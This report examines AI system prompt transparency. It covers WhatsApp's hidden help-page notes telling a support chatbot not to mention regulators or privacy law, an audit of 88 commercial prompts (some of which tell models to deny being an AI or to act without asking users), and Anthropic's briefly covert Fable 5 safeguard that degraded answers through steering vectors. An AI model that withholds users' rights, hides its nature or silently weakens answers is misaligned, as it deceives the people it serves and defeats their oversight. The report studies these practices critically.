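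xAI's formal policies don't commit it to keeping the repository going. In its risk framework, xAI (2025) counts system prompts among its safeguards and says it uses them to tell its models not to deceive users. It then lists what it may publish: its adherence to the framework, benchmark results, its internal use of AI and surveys of its employees. Prompts are not on that list.

### Anthropic published first

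Anthropic published its system prompts almost nine months before xAI did in May 2025, although Neowin called xAI's release the first by a frontier AI company. Anthropic researcher Amanda Askell shared a prompt for Claude 3 on X in March 2024, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic reveals some of Claude's secret sauce* (2024). On August 26, 2024, the company added the prompts for three Claude models, each dated July 12, to its public documentation, as Willison (2024) reported in *Anthropic Release Notes*. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reveals system prompts that guide its Claude AI models’ behavior* (2024) quotes Anthropic's Alex Albert saying the company would log changes to the default prompts for its website and mobile apps.

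| | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Regular publication began | August 2024 | May 2025 |
| What prompted it | No incident; the company wanted more transparency | The "white genocide" replies |
| Products covered | Claude's website and mobile apps | Grok's website, several features on X and text added to API requests |
| Known omissions | Descriptions of the model's tools | Persona prompts; the old instructions of July 2025 |
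| Record of changes | Dated versions for each model | Revisions on GitHub |
| Latest known prompts | Claude Opus 4.7, April 2026 | November 2025, as of September 2026 |

Anthropic's record omits tool descriptions, which is a significant gap. Claude relies on them to decide when and how to use functions such as web search, so they can affect an answer as much as the rest of the prompt does. Anthropic's promise also covers only its chat apps, so it did not apply to the line that limited the length of Claude Code's responses.

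Anthropic's format makes edits harder to track because it puts the versions on one page. Willison had an AI tool turn that page into a series of files with artificial dates so that readers could compare Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.7 line by line. The comparison shows what Anthropic published for each model, but as with xAI, nobody outside the company can confirm that the servers use the same text.

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba did not disclose the system prompts of their frontier systems. OpenAI does publish the instructions for Codex, a separate product from ChatGPT. By April 2026, Willison was describing Anthropic as the only major lab that published the prompts of its chat systems. xAI's files were still on GitHub but were five months out of date. xAI was not obliged to update them for the public, although the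 EU's code of practice for AI asks its signatories to include the system prompt in their model reports.

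## WhatsApp's hidden support instructions and an audit of 88 commercial prompts

Unlike xAI and Anthropic, most companies that build products on language models don't publish the instructions they give the models, so outsiders usually learn about them from leaks and mistakes. In October 2026, Meta's messaging app WhatsApp accidentally exposed instructions for its support chatbot. A few months earlier, researchers at Stanford and other universities had searched the leaked and published prompts of 88 commercial AI products for instructions that protect users or work against them.

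### Hidden notes on WhatsApp's help pages

A web page can contain text that the browser never displays but that anyone can read in the page's source code. In *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator*, Saltman (2026) describes how the software company Redact noticed such text on WhatsApp's help pages on October 8. Redact then read and saved all 545 pages that the help centre links to. It found 102 hidden blocks of text written for an AI on 80 of them. In *WhatsApp help pages hid 102 AI orders, one barring regulator referrals*, Rijo (2026) reports that the text sat near an element named "HelpContentGalaxyLLMInclude" (LLM stands for large language model).

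Redact sells software that deletes people's old posts and messages in bulk, so it benefits from publicity about privacy problems at big platforms, but its main finding is easy to check. The Internet Archive saved a copy of the account-deletion page with the hidden text on October 9 and one without it on October 18. WhatsApp also confirmed to WIRED, which reported the findings on October 19, that the notes were instructions for the chatbot people reach when they message WhatsApp Support. The total of 102 still depends on Redact's own count.

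Most of the blocks were routine. According to The Hacker News' *WhatsApp Hid Instructions in Help Pages* (2026), they explained terms that people mix up, described paid plans or directed questions to the right page. In one, WhatsApp told the chatbot never to suggest entering a false age.

Two blocks were more troubling. The first was on the page about deleting an account. Users can delete a WhatsApp account only from the app on their main phone, while their number still works. Anyone who has lost the phone or the number has to wait. WhatsApp deletes a deactivated account after 30 days and an inactive one generally after 120 days, or 365 days in the United States. The page's visible text explains this. In the hidden text, WhatsApp repeated the waiting periods and added: "Do not recommend contacting any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority." It also told the chatbot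 not to suggest that WhatsApp could delete the account manually or to recommend using another phone with an active number.

The second block, on the page about reporting and blocking, applied once a user mentioned a lawyer, a court or legal action. From then on, the chatbot was not to quote WhatsApp's terms of service or privacy policy, or discuss the company's liability. It was also not to cite privacy laws such as the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, "including when a user raises them directly". Instead, it was to tell the user to consult a qualified legal professional.

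A few other blocks also limited what users could learn. For people who had lost their number, WhatsApp called waiting "the ONLY correct answer". In another block, it told the chatbot to say that WhatsApp handles reports internally and to give no further steps or timeframes.

### WhatsApp's explanation, and what remains unknown

WhatsApp told WIRED that the notes had appeared in the pages because of a bug, which it had fixed. A spokesperson said the company wanted its support chatbots "focused on providing the best advice to users about WhatsApp", and didn't want them to offer legal advice.

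This is a reasonable explanation for much of the second block. A chatbot that interpreted the GDPR or commented on WhatsApp's liability could mislead a user and create legal trouble for the company. But this risk doesn't justify the instruction about regulators. Telling someone that a regulator exists is not legal advice, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *WhatsApp-Bot sollte Aufsicht verschweigen*. WhatsApp's own privacy policy for Europe names the Irish Data Protection Commission and says users can complain to it. Cornelißen recommends giving a support bot a fixed answer that lawyers have approved, instead of forbidding the subject. The bot could then name the regulator without interpreting any law.

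The instruction about manual deletion is harder to judge. WhatsApp may have a good reason not to let support staff delete accounts on request, since a stranger could ask them to delete somebody else's. But the GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased, and The Hacker News notes that WhatsApp promises in its policy that users can always request this. The bot could have explained how to make the request. Without manual deletion, a European user would generally wait 120 days. Saltman's figure of up to a year is the American waiting period.

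Users keep their legal rights whatever a chatbot tells them, but someone who has never heard of the regulator is unlikely to complain to it. People who contact support often don't know what to do next.

Nobody outside the company knows whether the chatbot obeyed the notes, because Redact read the instructions but did not test the bot's answers. The public evidence doesn't show how long the notes had been on the pages. Redact found both troubling blocks still there on the evening of October 15, and by the early hours of October 18 all 102 blocks were gone. Cornelißen reports that they disappeared after WIRED asked WhatsApp about them. But WhatsApp described the bug as outsiders being able to read the notes. The company could fix that and still send the same instructions to the chatbot another way, so the removal doesn't show that WhatsApp dropped the rules.

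The chatbot probably received the hidden notes with the help page when it looked up an answer, not in its system prompt. If so, an auditor who read only the system prompt would have missed them. Redact found no such notes on 300 help pages from Facebook and Instagram, which run on the same system, but this doesn't rule out similar instructions stored elsewhere. WhatsApp's server also sent the notes to Google's and Bing's crawlers, so other companies' AI systems may have read them too.

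### How the researchers audited 88 prompts

WhatsApp's instructions came to light by accident, and they concern only one company. *AISPA* (Artificial Intelligence System Prompt Assurance), published in July 2026, is an attempt to examine commercial prompts systematically. The researchers took 88 prompts from six public GitHub collections, which contain both leaked and officially published texts. The prompts cover 37 general chatbots, 25 coding assistants, nine autonomous agents, five search and research tools, and 12 specialized products.

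The maintainers of the collections told the researchers that, to avoid prompts a chatbot has made up, they extract each one several times in separate chats and check that the results agree. The researchers also compared versions of the same product's prompt from different collections, using this measure:

overlap = 2 × matching characters ÷ (length of first text + length of second text)

Two identical texts score 100%. For 50 of the 88 prompts, the researchers found at least one other version to compare. Only 22 scored above 70%, and eight were nearly identical. A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a prompt is fake. The researchers' copy of the prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 had about 102,000 characters, while another collection's copy, which included full tool descriptions, had 237,000. Even if the longer copy contained every character of the shorter one, their overlap would be only

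2 × 102,000 ÷ (102,000 + 237,000) ≈ 60%.

A high score doesn't prove that a prompt is authentic either, because one collection may have copied from another. The other 38 prompts appeared in only one collection, so their authenticity depends on the maintainers' checks.

The researchers then judged individual passages, usually single sentences, on eight dimensions. They linked each dimension to articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The table paraphrases examples from the prompts.

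| Dimension | Protective instruction | Problematic instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Say that the assistant has no body or human experiences | Never admit to being an AI language model |
| Truthfulness | Never lie or make things up | Skip a trigger that makes no sense, and don't tell the user |
| Privacy | Warn users that others will see the data they share | Work a user's information into answers without explaining |
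| Safe use of tools | Never suggest harmful commands | If a command doesn't show the expected result, assume it worked |
| User control and manipulation | Do only what the user asked | Steer the conversation in a new direction unasked |
| Unsafe requests | Put safety rules above users' requests | Apply no restrictions to sexual fiction with violent themes |
| Harm prevention | Respond to a user's distress before anything else | Never discuss emotional topics or offer support |
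| Fairness and neutrality | Stay polite and neutral | Feel free to say offensive things |

A protective passage scored +1 and a problematic one −1. The researchers did not score instructions that a product needs to work. For example, they would skip an instruction to save a user's preferences with a memory tool but score an added clause that forbids saving sensitive information.

The scoring took three rounds. First, Claude Opus 4.6 read each prompt once per dimension and proposed passages and scores. The researchers told it to include doubtful cases because people would check its work. Six trained annotators then accepted, changed or rejected the proposals and could add passages that Claude had missed. Finally, three experts settled the labels. They called an instruction problematic only if all three agreed, since a false accusation could damage a company's reputation.

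The headline figure is 3,249 instructions, but the final dataset contains 1,818 passages, perhaps because reviewers dropped some of the candidates. Nearly a quarter of the passages concern more than one dimension and so received more than one score. Of the 2,420 scores, 2,346 were protective and 74 problematic.

### Protective and problematic instructions

Of the 88 products, 87 had at least one protective instruction, but only 21 (24%) had one in every dimension. Fourteen of those 21 were general chatbots. More than 90% of products had protective instructions about truthfulness and about user control, but only about 60% had any about privacy or unsafe requests.

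In 34 products (39%), the experts unanimously judged at least one instruction to be against users' interests. The most common kind concerned user control and appeared in 18% of products. Many of these instructions told coding assistants and autonomous agents to carry out planned actions without asking the user first. Some programmers choose such tools because they don't want to be asked repeatedly. An instruction to hide that the assistant is an AI is harder to defend, but both kinds of instruction lower a product's score by the same amount.

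The experts also set aside 29 passages in 15 products as a grey area. One prompt told the model never to end a conversation or suggest ending it. Others encouraged the model to imitate a human, let users override its default behaviour, or relaxed its rules on political or sexual content. If the experts had counted all of these as problematic, the share of products with a problematic instruction could have reached at most

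(34 + 15) ÷ 88 ≈ 56%.

The true figure would be lower if some of the 15 products were already among the 34. The rate of harmful instructions therefore depends partly on what auditors count as harmful.

Anthropic had the best record, with an average of 62.3 protective instructions and 0.1 problematic ones per product. Amazon averaged 42.0 protective instructions, and Cline, which makes a coding assistant, averaged 39.5. GitHub and Cursor, which also make coding tools, had moderate numbers of protective instructions but ranked among the companies with the most problematic ones. Venice was the only company with more problematic instructions than protective ones, averaging 3.0 problematic and 2.0 protective.

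The major chatbots' prompts have become more protective from one version to the next.

| Company | Earliest version | Protective instructions | Latest version | Protective instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 81 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 25 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 83 |
| xAI | Grok-1 | 5 | Grok-4.2 | 21 |

Grok's problematic instructions rose from four in the first version to six in the second, fell to none by Grok 4, and rose again to two in Grok 4.2.

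Across all products, the average number of protective instructions rose from 15.0 in 2024 to 38.4 at the end of 2025. The share of products with a problematic instruction peaked at 67% in early 2025, fell to 19% by the third quarter and rose to 29% in the fourth. The researchers excluded the four products from 2026 from the trend because they considered them too few, which left 84 products across five periods, an average of about 17 per period. One or two products could therefore account for the last rise.

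### Problems with the counts

The number of protective instructions is a poor measure of how well a prompt protects users, because longer prompts have more room for them. Between 2024 and the end of 2025, the average prompt grew from about 9,000 characters to over 30,000. The number of protective instructions per 1,000 characters therefore fell:

2024: 15.0 ÷ 9 ≈ 1.7

End of 2025: 38.4 ÷ 30 ≈ 1.3

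The prompt for Claude Opus 4.6, among the highest scorers, had about 0.8 protective instructions per 1,000 characters. Much of a long prompt may have nothing to do with protecting users, so this density doesn't make it a bad prompt. But it does mean that protective instructions increased partly because prompts got longer.

The researchers also calculated a balance for each product, by subtracting the problematic instructions from the protective ones and dividing by the total. Venice's averages give

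(2 − 3) ÷ (2 + 3) = −20%.

If a longer prompt had the same three problematic instructions and 50 protective ones, its balance would be

(50 − 3) ÷ (50 + 3) ≈ 89%.

Users of both products would face the same number of harmful instructions. A company could also improve its score by adding sentences about honesty and safety without removing anything. The share of products with at least one problematic instruction avoids this problem, although a longer prompt still has more chances to contain one.

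The scoring also has a possible conflict of interest. Anthropic's model proposed the first labels, the researchers gave it the name of each product's maker, and Anthropic ranked first. The human reviewers could also see the companies' names, because the annotation software grouped the prompts by company. This doesn't show that the ranking is biased, since Anthropic publishes long prompts with many safety instructions and might have ranked first anyway. To test for bias, the researchers could hide the names and repeat the first round of labeling with another company's model.

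Their main evidence that the human labels were reliable is also fairly thin. Before starting, all six annotators labelled the same 20 passages, and their agreement was 0.933. If that is a simple rate of agreement on whether a passage is protective or problematic, much of it could be chance. About 97% of the final scores are protective. In a sample with the same proportions, two people who assigned labels at random would agree about

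0.97² + 0.03² ≈ 94%

of the time. The annotators then worked separately on different prompts, so the three experts had to catch any inconsistencies between them.

About 40% of the 88 "products" had a harmful instruction, but this doesn't measure the share of AI products on sale today that have one. Some prompts are easier to extract than others, so the collections may leave out the products whose makers protect their prompts best. The 88 also include several versions of the same chatbot, old and new, such as six generations each from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

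System prompts can quickly become outdated. *Who Controls the Conversation?* gives an example from Claude's published prompts. Within months, Anthropic went from allowing some creative writing with sexual or violent themes to prohibiting graphic scenes of either kind. An auditor could have scored the same product differently depending on which version they found.

Even a complete and current prompt doesn't establish how a product behaves, because models don't always follow their prompts, and the researchers did not test the 88 products. They treat the scarcity of instructions about unsafe requests as a gap in protection, but a product may refuse such requests because of its training or a separate safety classifier. The 76% of products whose prompts don't cover every dimension may therefore protect their users better than their prompts suggest. Problematic instructions are better evidence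 than missing ones, since somebody wrote them and presumably wanted the model to follow them.

### What users want to know

*AISPA* argues for more openness by citing a survey in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, by Neumann, Pi and Singh, as showing that nearly 90% of users wanted more transparency about system prompts. The survey's results are somewhat less clear-cut. Of the 109 participants, 68% definitely wanted transparency, 21% said it depended on the situation and 11% didn't want it. Those who said it depended often mentioned sensitive data, or legal, medical and financial advice, and some wanted to see the prompt when the AI refused a request. The WhatsApp user who can't delete an account and asks a company chatbot about it is in a situation close to the ones they described.

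The participants' most popular choice was the complete prompt, at 27%, followed by a summary of it, at 23%. In the settings menu, the complete prompt received 47% of the choices, but summaries were more popular at the start of a new chat. About 60% of participants wanted information when they first used a product, and 55% wanted it after an update. A notice after an update would have told Grok's users about some of the changes they had to discover from its answers.

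About 73% of participants accepted that publishing prompts could create security risks, and 57% accepted that people could misuse the text. Still, more than half saw no personal reason for prompts to be hidden from them. Some influence over the prompt appealed to 79%, but only 8% wanted to edit it without restrictions.

The sample was small and entirely English-speaking, and 44% of participants used AI at least daily. They also answered after reading an explanation of system prompts with real examples, so they may be more interested than ordinary users. People who say they want a full prompt might not read one of 100,000 characters. The survey is better evidence that users object to complete secrecy than that they would use any particular kind of disclosure.

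### Confidential review and certificates

*AISPA* proposes a confidential review of prompts before launch. A prompt that met the standards could receive a certificate, and the public could look up which products had one. If a prompt failed, its developer would get a detailed report and advice on how to fix it. Regulators would have something definite to check, and companies would not have to reveal their prompts to competitors or attackers.

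Such a review could have caught WhatsApp's instruction about regulators before any user encountered it. Auditors could have objected to the instruction itself and asked for a lawyer-approved answer in its place, without knowing how often the chatbot followed it. But they would need to see every instruction the model receives, including those in documents it looks up. If the notes reached the chatbot through the help pages and WhatsApp had submitted only the system prompt, the product could have passed.

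Confidentiality also means that users would learn from a certificate that a prompt had passed, but not how the auditors decided difficult cases, such as an instruction to keep a conversation going. Competent auditors could disagree about such an instruction, and a company that could choose its auditor would have a reason to pick a lenient one. The researchers acknowledge that auditing often lacks clear, enforceable standards and that auditors may need oversight themselves. It would help if auditors published their criteria and their reasons for borderline decisions, which they could often do without revealing the prompt.

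*Who Controls the Conversation?* proposes combining disclosure and audit. Companies would give users a short summary, with the full details in the settings, and would record each change to the prompt, including when and why it was made and who approved it. Outside auditors would check the companies' work. Neumann, Pi and Singh warn that standards can turn into "compliance theatre", in which companies complete the paperwork without protecting anyone, so they want companies to keep testing the system's behaviour after launch as well as reviewing its instructions.

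The most serious practical difficulty is how often prompts change. xAI revised the published prompt for one Grok feature several times in a single week in July 2025, and Anthropic's harmful line in Claude Code lasted only four days. A review before launch would have missed both. Requiring a new review for every edit would prevent companies from making urgent repairs, but requiring none would let a company pass the audit and add a harmful instruction the next day. One compromise would be to let companies make urgent changes immediately if they report them to the auditor, with the certificate lapsing if nobody reviews the changes within a few days.

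## Claude Fable 5: safeguards designed to be invisible

WhatsApp's hidden notes and the 88 commercial prompts were at least written instructions, so anyone who got hold of them could judge them. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that could also alter the model's internal calculations, and designed it so that users would not notice. After an outcry, the company apologized and, within two days, replaced it with a visible version.

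### One model under two names

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 generally and Claude Mythos 5 to selected customers. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two models have the same weights but different safeguards. Fable's classifiers flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as signs of distillation (collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model). Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged requests instead, and users were notified, so Fable performed about as well as Opus on hacking tasks.

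Anthropic released Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards to the partners in Project Glasswing, a program for organizations that defend critical software. It also planned a third configuration, which would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones, for a small number of life scientists. One trained model could therefore support at least three deployed systems.

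### The safeguard that gave no notice

In its launch post, Anthropic promised to discuss each of Fable's new safeguards but covered only those three areas. The 319-page system card describes a fourth safeguard, which applied to requests for help developing frontier language models, the most advanced kind. Anthropic's examples were building the systems for a model's first and largest round of training, spreading training over many machines, and designing AI chips.

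Willison (2026) reproduced the original passage, which Jonathon Ready had pointed out, in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Anthropic wrote that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user" and that Fable would not hand the request to another model. Fable would still answer, but methods "such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning" would make its answers less effective. The words "such as" leave room for other methods, and Anthropic did not estimate there how much worse the answers would be.

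Prompt modification means changing the text before the model receives it, for instance by adding an instruction to answer only in general terms. The other two methods work inside the model.

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. Researchers can average those numbers over many thorough answers, do the same for vague ones, and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a steering vector. Adding a multiple of it while the model is running makes the answers more or less thorough:

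h′ = h + αv

Here h is the list of numbers a layer produced, v is the steering vector and α is its strength. When α is zero, the model behaves as usual.

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones alone. In a common version, the software adds the product of two narrow tables of numbers, B and A, to a large table of original weights, W:

W′ = W + BA

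If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, B might have only eight columns and A only eight rows. The extra weights then amount to

(4,096 × 8 + 8 × 4,096) ÷ (4,096 × 4,096) ≈ 0.4%

of the original ones. An add-on this small is cheap to store, and the software can apply it to some requests and not to others.

Prompt modification is clearly an override, but steering vectors and extra weights are harder to classify. A steering vector leaves the trained weights unchanged but alters the model's output. The extra weights come from training, so a model running with them is, strictly speaking, a different trained model. In practice, both can work as overrides because staff can switch them on for one request and off for the next. OpenAI's switchable refusal boundary for GPT-6 Astra is similarly hard to classify.

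An auditor who read every system prompt and blocklist and checked the original weights would find no trace of a steering vector. The auditor would also need a list of the vectors and add-ons, and a record of when the software applied each one. DeepSeek's filters showed users error codes or text that vanished from the screen, but a weakened answer from Fable would come with no such sign. Outsiders couldn't compare the answer with one from a private copy of the model either, because Anthropic doesn't release its weights.

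### How many requests it affected

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, or three requests in 10,000, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. For those organizations, however, the effect could have been large. Suppose they made up 0.1% of customers, sent 0.1% of all requests and received all the weakened answers. Then the safeguard affected

0.03% ÷ 0.1% = 30%

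of their requests. If they were heavy users who sent 1% of all requests, the share would be 3%. Anthropic did not publish the figures needed to choose between these cases.

The difference affects how suspicious a user should have been of a bad answer. Suppose that Fable gives a bad answer to 5% of ordinary requests (an invented rate) and that every weakened answer is bad. Among 10,000 requests from all customers, there would be about 500 ordinary mistakes and three weakened answers, so the safeguard would account for only 0.6% of the bad answers. In an organization where it affected 30% of requests, 1,000 requests would produce 300 weakened answers and 35 ordinary mistakes, so the safeguard would account for about 90%. Most people who suspected sabotage would have been wrong, while a chip designer might usually have been right, but neither could tell from an answer whether it had been weakened.

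### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic wanted to limit this kind of help because it feared speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". It admitted it was uncertain how severe the risk was. Its terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but it expected the most worrying developers to ignore them. As Anthropic described it, though, the safeguard responded to the subject of a request, so it would have weakened the answers regardless of how careful the developer was.

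Anthropic hid the limit for a different reason. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company explained that users can probe a visible safeguard. An attacker can reword a request until the notice stops appearing, learning a little more about the boundary with each attempt. Making a safeguard robust against this takes time, and Anthropic wanted to release Fable quickly. It argued that an invisible safeguard could be narrower and would have "very few false positives" (harmless requests treated as dangerous).

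*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains this trade-off more fully in its discussion of Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers. Anthropic deliberately refuses many requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary still reaches nothing dangerous. It calls these extra refusals a "safety margin", and it made the margin much larger for Fable than for any earlier launch.

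The argument has some merit, since attackers do learn from notices. But Anthropic could not rely on users to test its claim about false positives. Users who are wrongly switched to Opus can complain, and the company uses those complaints to narrow its classifiers, but users who got a weak answer with no explanation couldn't be confident that a safeguard had caused it. Anthropic could have checked a sample of flagged requests itself, but outsiders would have had to trust its result.

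Secrecy would also have been less effective against a rich competitor than against a small research group. A large laboratory can run the code it receives, rephrase the request and compare the results with those from other models, while a student with a limited budget may conclude that the idea didn't work.

### The critics' case

Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals. For scientists, the practical problem is reproducibility. If a researcher asks Fable to write training code and the resulting model performs badly, the cause could be the research idea, an ordinary mistake by Fable or a deliberately weakened answer. Another group might word the request slightly differently, avoid the classifier and get a better result, and neither group would know why.

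*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports several objections about competition. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same, which would increase its power over them. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that companies use AI safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, suggested that Fable would become "a bit dumb" when people worked on AI for Alzheimer's disease.

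Neyshabur's example goes beyond what Anthropic described, since most medical AI research doesn't involve building a frontier language model. But users had no way to check how the classifier treated borderline work. Howard's point about internal use is better supported, because the system card describes how Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5 extensively. A heading in the revised card also calls the original measures "our competitive use safeguards".

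None of this proves that Anthropic acted mainly to protect its business. A company that feared careless competitors might well choose the same safeguard as one that wanted to stay ahead, but the two would be more likely to differ over exemptions. A company worried only about carelessness could let developers with strong safety practices apply for full access, as Anthropic does for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's help pages mention no such program for AI development.

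The safeguard also conflicted with a concern in Anthropic's risk assessment, which lists undermining research at other AI developers among the ways a misaligned Claude could cause harm. With the invisible safeguard, Anthropic would have made Claude less useful to some of those developers without telling them. The original card had a footnote in that part of the assessment about the alignment of models running the safeguard. Anthropic removed the footnote after the reversal.

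Critics disagreed about how much needed to change. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called the hidden restriction "appalling". But in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use the cybersecurity and biology filters, which notify users when triggered. Willison welcomed the move to a visible safeguard for AI development but wanted Anthropic to drop that category of refusals.

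### Disclosure and reversal

Anthropic disclosed the practice in the system card but not in the answers it affected, so customers could know that some answers would be weaker but not which ones. Many would not have known even that, since few people read a 319-page document. But critics were discussing the passage within hours of the release. Without that passage, outsiders would have had little chance of noticing a change to three requests in 10,000, so the quick reversal depended on a disclosure that the company could have left out.

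By June 10 Anthropic had told Fortune that it would make the safeguard visible to users, and a spokesperson apologized for "the wrong tradeoff". Users would be notified when a flagged request went to Opus 4.8, and developers using the API would get a reason for each refusal. The spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives as the company refined its classifiers.

Anthropic issued a revised system card on June 11 and said in the changelog that it had changed both the safeguard and its description. The changelog doesn't reproduce the old wording, so readers have to rely on copies such as Willison's. A day later the US government imposed export controls on both models, and Anthropic suspended them for everyone. The invisible safeguard was therefore in public use for about three days at most.

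Some reports confused the invisible frontier AI safeguard with the visible ones. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* described Fable as quietly sending requests to a lesser model. Anthropic had originally said that requests caught by this safeguard would not fall back to another model, and it promised notices for the three kinds of request that did. The safeguard began rerouting requests only when Anthropic reversed the policy and made the safeguard visible.

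### What users see after a fallback

Anthropic's revised card and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explain that the notice depends on how the customer uses Claude.

| How the request arrives | What happens when a classifier flags it | What the customer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's website or apps | An Opus model answers | A notice of the switch and a label naming the model |
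| The same, with automatic switching off | The conversation pauses | The user can edit the message or send it to a weaker model |
| API, default settings | The software blocks the request | A refusal with a category |
| API, with fallback switched on | The chosen fallback model answers | The response data records the switch |

These notices may not reach everyone. On the API, a refusal arrives with status code 200, which normally means a request succeeded, so a developer's program has to check the separate stop reason to recognize a block. A company that builds its own app on Claude could also switch on the fallback without telling its users. Even a visible notice can puzzle a user who typed nothing about the forbidden subject, because the classifiers also examine files, search results and anything else Fable reads.

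Anthropic also uses billing to discourage probing, without hiding the boundary. It charges for requests that its biology, distillation or frontier AI classifiers block before Fable writes anything, which it says is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks. An attacker who tries thousands of wordings pays for each failure, but so does an innocent customer whose request is wrongly refused, though Anthropic says these categories had its lowest false positive rates as of September 2026.

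That last claim weakens the original case for secrecy. In June, Anthropic chose invisibility partly to avoid false positives, but three months later it counted the visible frontier AI classifier among its most precise. However, it published no false positive rates, and "lowest" is only a comparison with its other classifiers. Anthropic may also have had to choose in June between releasing an invisible safeguard immediately and taking more time to build a good visible one.

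### Changes through Fable 5.2

Fable returned on July 1 with a stricter cybersecurity classifier. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one. Anthropic reported that every model it tested could produce the same exploit, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. It trained the new classifier anyway, which blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

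Some users concluded that the model had become worse. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that an outside benchmarking group needed a day to show that the weights were the same and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. The post calls this rerouting quiet, although Anthropic had promised a notice. Part of the explanation may be that the notice names the model that answered but doesn't tell users that Anthropic has just made its classifier stricter. People who see more fallbacks can easily blame the model.

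On August 6, Anthropic changed the classifier on its own apps and platform, cutting biology fallbacks by about 85%. Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services were to get the change later. For a time, two customers could send Fable 5 the same biology question and get answers from different models because they had bought access through different companies. Professional work in areas such as virology and drug design still fell back to Opus 5 after the update.

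Fable 5.1 followed on September 1. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, some users could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Anthropic wrote in its system card that Fable 5.1 would let users look for vulnerabilities in source code, as Opus 5 already did. Axios also quoted the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, whose customers wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these interventions. Commercial pressure, as well as better classifiers, may therefore have influenced how strict the safeguards were.

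Anthropic later applied the frontier AI safeguard to Opus 5.5, a cheaper model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* states that Opus 5.5 passes a narrow set of frontier AI requests to Opus 5, such as some work on low-level software for AI chips. Users see a notice in these cases too.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, again as one model under two names. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the only difference is that Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly for biology and cybersecurity. Organizations can apply for Mythos through two verification programs, one for life sciences and one for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes these programs as recently expanded.

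### Vetted access as an exemption

Access to Mythos is an exemption from Fable's rules, so it resembles a place on Meta's cross-check list, but the reason for it is easier to defend. A hospital's security team may need to write an exploit to test whether its systems are vulnerable, and a vaccine researcher may need to grow the virus the vaccine targets. Without exemptions, Anthropic would have to refuse to help with this work or offer the same help to everyone.

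OpenAI similarly distinguishes between accounts, with Daybreak Blue for verified defenders and a stricter configuration for accounts it suspects of misuse. It has published how differently Astra handles exploit requests under Daybreak Blue and standard access. To exempt an account, Anthropic mainly removes or relaxes the classifiers around the model, while OpenAI can also switch between stricter and looser behaviour that Astra learned in training. An auditor could check Anthropic's exemption by listing the classifiers active on each account. For OpenAI's, the auditor would also have to test how Astra behaves in each configuration.

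Both programs are more accountable than cross-check was before the leaks. The public knows they exist, they have stated purposes, and organizations can apply, so an applicant that Anthropic rejects at least knows that it lacks access. Meta employees added many of the users on cross-check's list, and some businesses qualified through the revenue they generated. At launch, Mythos 5 cost the same as Fable 5, so customers couldn't avoid the safeguards just by paying more.

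Outsiders have also had some influence over Anthropic's arrangements. The US Department of Commerce's testing centre, CAISI, examined Fable's old and new cybersecurity safeguards before the model returned and, by Anthropic's account, found them extraordinarily strong. The US government also approved restoring Mythos 5 for a group of American organizations on June 26, four days before it lifted the controls on Fable. Government involvement provides some check on the company's choices, but a government can have its own reasons for favouring domestic customers, and testing the safeguards doesn't show whether Anthropic selects customers fairly.

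Anthropic's help pages show organizations where to apply, but not how many it accepts or why it turns others away. A public program can still favour big spenders or exclude competitors if nobody outside the company can examine its decisions. Anthropic would need to record the reason for each exemption, the safeguards it lifted, who approved it and when it expires. Rejected applicants should get an explanation and a way to appeal. Publishing every customer's name could help attackers choose which accounts to steal, but an independent auditor could read the full list in confidence. The most useful check would be to compare accepted and rejected applicants with similar purposes to see whether spending or competition with Anthropic explains the different decisions.

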